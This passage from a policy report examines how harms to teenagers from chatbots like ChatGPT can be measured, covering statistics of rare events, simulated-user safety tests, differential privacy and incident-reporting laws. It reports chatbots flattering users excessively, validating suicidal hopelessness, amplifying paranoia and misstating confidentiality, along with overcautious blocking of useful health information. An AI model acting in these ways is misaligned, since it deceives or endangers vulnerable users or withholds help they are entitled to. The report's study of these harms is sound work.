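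If each hotline figure comes from 251 independent responses, a change of ten percentage points would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. The true uncertainty is larger, because responses in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. The comparison also cannot show that the teen version caused the fall. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, and adults' responses could then have changed too. Testers would need to send the same prompts from adult accounts before and after the launch to separate the two explanations.

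OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. Both claims could be true, because the number of displays can rise even when OpenAI's system misses a larger share of the people who need a hotline. It could rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT, more of them are in crisis, or the system identifies more users as minors. To show whether that share changed, OpenAI would also have to publish the number of conversations that called for a hotline.

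The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The measurements do not fully support that recommendation, because they do not show how many teenagers ChatGPT helps or what those teenagers would use instead. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it alone controls its research, and its harsh rating gives little sign that the funding made it more lenient.

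### What tests with simulated users can measure

Testers who invent a user know that user's age and how serious the situation is, so they can count the crises a chatbot misses. The company would find these missed crises in its own records only if someone read a sample of the conversations its software had not flagged.

OpenAI runs similar tests itself. When it launched the teen version, it added results for under-18s to its system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. The tests for under-18s cover difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They can show whether the model follows the rules for teenagers when the user is identified as one, but not whether the product recognises teenagers or alerts their parents.

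*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products from several companies: three Character.AI characters, Replika, and four general chatbots. Most of the researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second language model then marked harmful responses, such as those that agreed with the user's hopelessness or took the place of professional care.

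The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and the general chatbots averaged 5.0. The general chatbots varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as many as the best companion app, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Even those two showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations.

Each chatbot had only 40 conversations with the two simulated teenagers. By the rule of three, a harmful response that appeared in none of them could still occur in about 7% of similar conversations. The simulated users also spoke as people in Singapore do, so American teenagers might get different responses. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the language model applied them. A model playing a desperate teenager may also write quite differently from a real teenager.

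Tests of this kind cannot show how often real teenagers have such conversations or how the responses affect them. OpenAI can measure the frequency from its own records, but measuring the effects requires information from outside the chat.

### What conversation records leave out

If a teenager writes about suicide and never returns, the conversation record looks the same whether the teenager recovered, switched to another chatbot, lost interest or died. Researchers in a drug trial would contact a patient who stopped participating, but a chatbot company normally would not contact the user. Its count of users who stopped writing would therefore include both teenagers who recovered and teenagers who died.

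Teenagers also use several apps. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT but talks about self-harm with a companion chatbot would appear in OpenAI's data as a pupil with no problems. If the teenager later came to harm, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that chatbots played no part, and the companion chatbot's developer might never hear of the case.

Accounts also don't always match individual people. If a mother and son share an account, the age model produces one estimate for both. A son who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account to examine. If he opens a second account, he will look like two users, each with only part of his exposure. These errors make it harder to compare light and heavy users, much as errors in age make it harder to compare minors and adults.

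Researchers could link ChatGPT accounts to hospital and death records to find out what happened to teenagers after their conversations. The Vaccine Safety Datalink similarly connects vaccinations to later diagnoses, but its health-care organisations already know who their patients are and have both kinds of record. OpenAI may know little more than an email address and would need each teenager's name and date of birth to find the right medical file.

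### The cost to privacy

Collecting this information could do harm. Age checks based on identity documents or photographs would misclassify fewer users, but they would also attach a real name to conversations about abuse, sexuality or suicide. A data breach would be much worse than one involving anonymous accounts. Some teenagers might also stop writing honestly if they thought a parent or hospital could find out, which would make the records less useful.

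Teenagers may misunderstand who can learn about their conversations. According to Tech Times UK, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT tells teenagers it will not tell anyone about them. That would be false if the teenager's account were linked to a parent's and the parental alerts worked. OpenAI says it limits what it shares with parents, so an alert need not reveal the whole conversation.

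Researchers can count conversations without reading them. A language model can label each one, for instance by whether the user mentioned self-harm and whether the response included a hotline, and staff can then see only the totals. An independent body could match accounts from the company with diagnoses from hospitals and publish only the rates for each group, so that neither the company nor the hospitals would see the other's data. Someone would still have to handle the names during the matching, and the totals would include any mistakes the language model made.

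Even totals can identify a person. If a company reports one suicide attempt among its 13-year-old users in a small town, neighbours may guess who it was. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the figures. It guarantees that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

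With ε at 0.1, no person's record can change the probability of a result by more than about 11%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 14. Noise of that size hardly affects a total of 1,000 cases, but it would hide the harm in the first section's example of an imaginary drug, where the subgroup had 10 cases when only 1 was expected. With ε at 1, the noise falls to 1.4 and the harm becomes visible, but the guarantee is much weaker because one person's record could make a result 2.7 times as likely. A rule against publishing any count below 10 would have a similar drawback, since the protection is strongest for small groups, where averages are also most likely to hide a harm.

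One answer is to let a few approved investigators see the exact counts under strict supervision and publish only noisy versions. The public would have to trust the investigators, but the investigators could search small groups without exposing anyone.

### A product that changes before the evidence arrives

Codeine was chemically the same drug in 2012 as in 1969, so the FDA could combine reports from 43 years. But in the year before October 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models and introduced age prediction, more frequent break reminders, new kinds of alert and the teen version.

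Each change makes earlier evidence less useful. The institute's July tests covered a version for teenagers that OpenAI replaced in August. Liao and colleagues collected their results between May and July 2026 and call them a snapshot, because companies update these products without publishing version numbers. A parent who reads the October assessment in December cannot tell whether the alerts still fail the same way.

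When a harm is rare, a company may replace a version of its chatbot before anyone has seen enough cases to judge it. Suppose a subgroup of users normally has 13 suicide attempts a year, or one every four weeks, and a new version doubles the rate. If the company replaces that version after four weeks, analysts should expect two attempts instead of one. But two or more would occur by chance 26% of the time even if the new version had no effect on the rate. After a full year, they should expect 26 attempts instead of 13, and a count that high would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand.

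Analysts could combine several versions to get more cases, but this would average a harmful version with safer ones. The users of the harmful version would then be another subgroup whose harms are hidden in a total. To avoid this, the company needs to record which version of the model, safety filters and hidden instructions produced each response. Dai and colleagues suggested testing batches of a medicine for an excess of reports, and analysts could test versions of a chatbot in the same way.

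If OpenAI also keeps old versions, investigators can rerun a conversation that ended badly, as Balendran and colleagues proposed for medical AI. Enough reruns would show whether the dangerous response was typical or rare. Investigators could also try the current version to see whether the problem remains. The later messages in a long conversation would fit the new responses less well, because the teenager wrote them in reply to the original ones.

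Frequent changes give OpenAI opportunities to test their effects. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so for a time some teenagers had them and others did not. A gradual launch can serve as a randomised trial if the company chooses at random who receives the change first. The company has to plan the comparison beforehand, because no comparison group remains once everyone has the new version.

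## Laws and proposals for reporting AI harms

OpenAI chose which figures about its teenage users to publish. New laws in the European Union, California and New York leave AI companies less choice. Some require companies to report certain harms, and others give the public a place to complain. For detecting harm to a subgroup, it also matters whether a law makes companies provide the number and ages of their users.

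### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or sorts job applications. Article 72 requires these companies to collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as people use it. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

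The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 if someone died, and within two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or the breach was widespread. The European Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, gives examples of indirect harm, such as a doctor treating a patient wrongly because an AI system misread a scan.

A company might have to report that its loan software discriminates against a group, because the EU AI Act's reporting rules cover breaches of fundamental rights. The monitoring required by Article 72 should give the company the data to detect such discrimination, but the article does not list the groups the company must compare.

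These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the act complain to a national authority. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes such provisions as "only high level" because they don't specify how an authority should learn from many complaints together.

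General chatbots are not normally high-risk systems, so Articles 72 and 73 would not cover a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. The act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), an article on chatbots and mental illness, notes that these rules include tracking serious incidents. Developers must also report them to the Commission's AI Office.

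### California's three laws

California's SB 243 (2025) requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors that they are talking to an AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The text of SB 243 also requires companies to report every year, from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

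*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) lists what these reports contain: how many times the company referred users to crisis services, how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it keeps the chatbot from discussing them in prohibited ways. The list does not include users' ages, the number of users or what happened to anyone afterwards.

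The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis. One recognises 900 and refers each of them once, while the other recognises 300 and refers each of them three times. Both would report 900 referrals, although the second missed seven times as many people. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and each of those messages would add to the total if it counted as a referral.

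SB 53, also from 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If 60 people died by suicide after separate conversations with the same chatbot, the deaths would probably not qualify, because they would not be a single incident.

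New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have to alert regulators within 72 hours, and a new state office will charge them a fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The law firm Nelson Mullins wrote that the amended act appears to follow California's law closely.

California's newest law, SB 1119, focuses much more on children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and legislators named it after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law.

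Companies must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits. The audit reports are confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on them, according to *SB 1119*, a summary by the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy. Accounts of the bill differ on how much the attorney general will see. A California Senate press release indicates that auditors' findings go to the attorney general, but according to a CalMatters digest, the attorney general can request a report "for cause".

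The press release also lists an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the attorney general. A California Legislature analysis from June, before the final amendments, described this as a way for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. The version it analysed also gave approved researchers access to anonymised totals from the audits. Those totals would have to be broken down by age to reveal harm to 13-year-olds.

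### New York's ban on unsafe features

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law, S9051B, that prohibits companies from offering minors chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, and New Yorkers will be able to file complaints on a public website, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

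According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), New York's ban on these features also protects users whose age the company has not checked. It covers any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for uses such as customer service, so it should apply to ChatGPT as well as companion apps. An earlier New York law required companion services to refer suicidal users to a crisis centre and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025).

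The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that needs no government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. Deletion reduces the damage a data breach could do. But if a company keeps only a label of "minor" or "adult", nobody will be able to use its records to compare 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds.

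The table compares the laws.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | When | Who receives it | Are users' ages and numbers included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | National authority | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Suspected breaches of the act | Any time | National authority | Not required |
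| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies | Crisis referrals and safety procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | Not on the list |
| California SB 1119 | Consumers and auditors | Complaints and compliance with the law | Complaints at any time, audits yearly | Attorney general, with public summaries from 2028 | Not specified in the summaries |
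| New York S9051B | Anyone in New York | Suspected breaches of the ban | Any time | State complaints website | Not specified in the summaries |

### Whether these laws would have caught the teenage cases earlier

SB 1119 would have had the best chance of warning someone before Adam Raine died. He lived in California, and the law would have required OpenAI to alert his parents if ChatGPT detected a threat of self-harm. This would have worked only if OpenAI had identified him as a minor and its software had recognised the danger. Common Sense Media's tests of OpenAI's existing alerts suggest that parents cannot rely on either. An alert would have gone only to his family, so no regulator would have learned of the case.

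The complaint systems could have revealed the cases sooner after the deaths. Raine's and Sewell Setzer's families took months to sue, whereas a parent can file a complaint without a lawyer on the day they find the conversations. But the parent still has to find the conversations, and Setzer's family lived in Florida, which neither state's system covers.

The other laws would have helped much less. SB 243 would have produced a yearly total that identified no one, and SB 53 does not cover individual suicides. If Raine had lived in Europe, the EU's rules for powerful models might have required OpenAI to report his death, but only if OpenAI had learned of it and accepted that its model might have contributed.

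### Three proposals

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists the lack of incident reporting among the obstacles to learning about chatbots' risks. Researchers have proposed several remedies.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford University paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems in areas such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. It recommends that AI developers at first be required to report only narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model, and security breaches. Users and businesses could report anything else voluntarily. Regulators would expand the list of required reports as they learned which harms occur.

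They would also use existing systems where possible. Reports of faults in AI medical devices would still go to the FDA, which already collects them in its MAUDE database, and a central office could forward other reports to the right agency.

A narrow list works better for failures that are obvious from one event than for subgroup harms, where each case may look minor or have another explanation. Gailmard and colleagues write that their narrow starting point does not make existing risks such as bias less important, but under their scheme most evidence of bias would probably have to come from voluntary reports.

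*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, revised in June 2026, proposes reporting systems based on the public's experiences instead. Each system would cover one named product, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. Anyone the product affects could report a problem, possibly including users' friends and relatives. The organisation running the system would combine the reports over time, for instance with the sequential test tried on vaccine reports, and decide in advance which results should lead to action. That organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

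The paper's main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it excessively flattering. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. The paper acknowledges that the delusions were probably harder to fix. It also suggests that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of complaints, while the Reddit posts remained separate stories. Complaints about a flaw that affects a small group are less likely to spread on social media, so that group has more to gain from a formal reporting system.

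Reports about one product have already revealed a difference between groups. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the flagged videos, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English.

Dohnány and colleagues propose a public scheme through which users and people who work with the public, such as teachers and therapists, could report new dangers from chatbots. It is modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which patients and health workers use to report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator, the MHRA. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote the paper had seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to be contributing to their illness.

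Their article also contains a simulation of how this might happen. One copy of an OpenAI model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that the model can behave this way, but real patients might react differently.

A therapist's report could include the patient's diagnosis, which a chatbot company usually does not know. If therapists asked their patients about chatbots, these reports could help analysts find harm to people with bipolar disorder, for example. Dohnány and colleagues therefore want such questions to become part of routine assessments. Three of the authors work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, but the proposal would expose those companies to more scrutiny.

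All three proposals still need a denominator, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how Britain's statistics office continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. AI companies could supply the number of users in each age group in the same way.

### Too many poor reports

A public complaints system may attract large numbers of vague, mistaken or malicious reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* compares this danger to "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product together. Gailmard and colleagues would limit the problem by defining mandatory reports narrowly, but this does not help with voluntary ones.

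An agency can estimate how many complaints are genuine by investigating a random sample. Suppose it receives 10,000 complaints, checks 400 at random and finds that 30% describe a real problem. It can then estimate that about 3,000 are genuine, give or take 450. But if a subgroup sent 2% of the complaints, only about eight of the 400 would come from that group, too few for a reliable estimate. The agency would need to check a larger share of complaints from small groups.

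### Companies that stop looking

A duty to report can also discourage a company from finding out about harms. Most of these duties begin only when the company learns of an incident, and a company that never reads risky conversations will learn of few incidents. SB 1119 could have this effect, since a company whose chatbot detects fewer threats of self-harm has to alert parents less often.

Suppose two chatbots each respond dangerously in 1% of conversations about suicide. One company reviews 20,000 of these conversations and reports 200 dangerous responses, while the other reviews 1,000 and reports 10. A regulator who compared only the totals would conclude that the company that reviewed more conversations had a chatbot 20 times as dangerous.

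Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. They cite the American system for reporting aviation incidents, which keeps reports anonymous and shields pilots who use it from penalties such as losing their licence. The comparison is limited because a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong, whereas a chatbot company may have to search for failures. Protection from punishment does not fund that search.

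Requiring companies to look for harms would deal with this more directly. In the example, if both companies also had to report how many conversations they had reviewed, the regulator would see the same 1% rate. The conversations would have to be a random sample, preferably chosen by an auditor. Otherwise, a company could review only conversations it expected to be harmless. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act already requires active monitoring of high-risk systems, but it does not cover ordinary chatbots. SB 1119's audits could do something similar if auditors examine conversations as well as written policies.

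### Privacy, cost and the power to act

Looking for harms requires people or software to examine private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, especially in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. They suggest sharing data in ways that protect privacy, or limiting usage monitoring to businesses in high-risk industries. The second option would exclude teenagers' conversations with chatbots at home. Complaints raise fewer privacy concerns because people choose what to send, although a parent who submits a child's transcript makes that choice for the child.

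Cost is another objection. A California Legislature analysis from May 2026 lists the tasks SB 1119 would give the attorney general, including writing rules for auditors, setting up the complaint system, arranging access for researchers and publishing the yearly report. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the Stanford researchers, argues that a reporting system does not need a new agency or massive spending, because governments can start small and work with partners.

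University researchers could do some of the analysis. Gailmard and colleagues cite RADAR, a group that found some drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone. However, independent projects often run out of money. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* mentions UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

Even good reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. The same paper contrasts VAERS, whose analysts look for unusual patterns across reports, with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. According to the paper, no known enforcement or legislation had resulted from insights in the database, although academics had found worrying patterns in it. New York's website could have the same problem if officials treat each complaint only as possible grounds for a fine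 and never compare complaints by age or product.

Gailmard and colleagues reply that American agencies such as the FDA and the FTC already have powers over unsafe or deceptive products, and that reports would show lawmakers where those powers fall short. Their argument is more convincing for medical devices than for chatbots, because the FDA can seek a recall of a faulty device. State attorneys general can sue a chatbot company, but a lawsuit may take years, and the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

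### The case against heavier rules for children's chatbots

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that many of the new rules could harm the children they are meant to protect. By August 2026, American states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots. Many copied rules for social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans. Companies required to prevent vaguely defined "harm" may block useful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. Conflicting state laws would also be expensive to follow.

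Ambrose also argues that chatbots could help where no therapist is available, citing a shortage of mental health professionals that affects more than 122 million Americans. That is plausible, but the best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot designed for treatment and tested on adults.

The Business Council of New York State similarly objected that New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, for much the same reason. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wanted a solution that did not effectively ban the technology for young people.

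These arguments are mainly against restrictions, and Ambrose is more favourable to reporting. The ITIF paper supports crisis referrals and the annual reports under SB 243, and calls for more research on how companion chatbots affect children. It opposes time limits, which SB 1119 imposes. Better surveillance could help settle that disagreement by showing whether long sessions lead to more crises and whether limits drive teenagers to less careful services.

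Ambrose proposes that parents set a "child flag" on a device to tell apps and websites that the user is a minor, instead of having every user's age checked. This would avoid collecting identity documents from adults and might give investigators better data than a model that guesses ages. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, the age model's mistakes made a fourfold gap between minors and adults appear to be 2.8-fold. If parents flagged only 40% of the minors and nobody flagged an adult, the measured gap would be about 3.4-fold.

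But unflagged children, like the minors an age model misses, may be in more danger than flagged children, which would make the measured gap smaller.
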